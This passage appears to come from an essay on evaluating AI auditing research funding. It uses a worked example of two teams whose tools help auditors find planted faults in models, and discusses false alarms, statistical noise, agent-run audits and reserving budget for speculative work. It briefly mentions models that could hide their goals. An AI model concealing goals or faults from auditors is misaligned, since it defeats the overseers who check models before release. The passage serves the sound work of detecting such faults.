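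| Year | Papers and tools, Team A | Papers and tools, Team B | Faults found without a new tool | Faults found with Team A's tool | Faults found with Team B's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 14 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 15 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| 3 | 19 | 6 | 13 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

Team A produced 49 papers and tools at about $245,000 each, while Team B produced only 12 at $1 million each. But by the third year, auditors using Team B's tool found 62.5 percent of the faults, compared with 35 percent for auditors using Team A's tool and 32.5 percent for auditors using neither.

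The auditors also examined 40 models without faults. In the third year, they raised false alarms on four of them unaided, ten with Team A's tool and six with Team B's. If one model in ten has a serious fault, Team B's tool would help auditors catch about three more faults per 100 models than they would unaided, but it would also add four or five false alarms. Team A's tool would add 13 or 14 false alarms and help them catch almost no additional faults.

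Whether Team B's tool is worth using depends on how bad a delayed release is compared with a missed fault. The user has to judge that, and the output scoreboard doesn't measure it.

Each team nominates its tool in advance because Team A has many more to choose from. If Team A could try eight useless tools and report only the best result, it would probably show some improvement by luck.

### Slow results and research without a user

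The example also shows that use-based measures can be imprecise. In the first year, Team A led on both scoreboards. With 40 audits per tool, however, a ten-percentage-point gap between the teams has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the lead could have been due to chance. A funder who cut the trailing team after a year would have cut Team B. Even in the third year, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 49 points.

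More audits would help, and AI agents make them affordable. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 investigations for each set of tools, 16 on each of 56 models. But repeated attempts on the same model are not independent tests, and the models had only 14 behaviors between them. Anthropic found that agents also make mistakes human auditors would not, so a program should occasionally check that the same tools help human auditors. For a young team, the program should probably use the results to help improve the tool, and not use them to decide funding until the second or third year.

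Use-based measures also favor work that gets used soon. A release team wants help with the model it has now, but the most serious dangers may come from models that nobody has built yet. Team B might have spent its money on a theory of how such models could hide their goals and scored nothing for three years. A strict test of use in 2007 would also have rejected many of the PSI structures that later made AlphaFold's training data more varied.

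Reserving a share of the budget is the best answer, though nobody knows how large the share should be. The PSI's advisers wanted to keep 30 percent of effort for technology and the centers' own questions, but that figure was a judgment rather than a measured result. The $6 million in the example is 20 percent of the budget, enough for 12 projects at $500,000 each. If each project has a 5 percent chance of producing something that later proves important, the chance that at least one does is about 46 percent.

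The reserved share would therefore more likely than not have nothing to show, even if the funder had chosen the projects well. The funder should decide in advance not to close the share after one disappointing round. Reviewers can still ask whether a project's results are correct, whether other researchers can repeat them, and whether the project tested an idea that could have failed.

Teams might try to move disappointing practical work into the reserved share, where projects don't need to have users. To prevent this, the program could make each team choose its category before starting and keep it. A team whose project has no user yet should also say who might use the result if it succeeds, even if that person's job does not exist today. The PSI's planners could easily have met that requirement by naming modelers.
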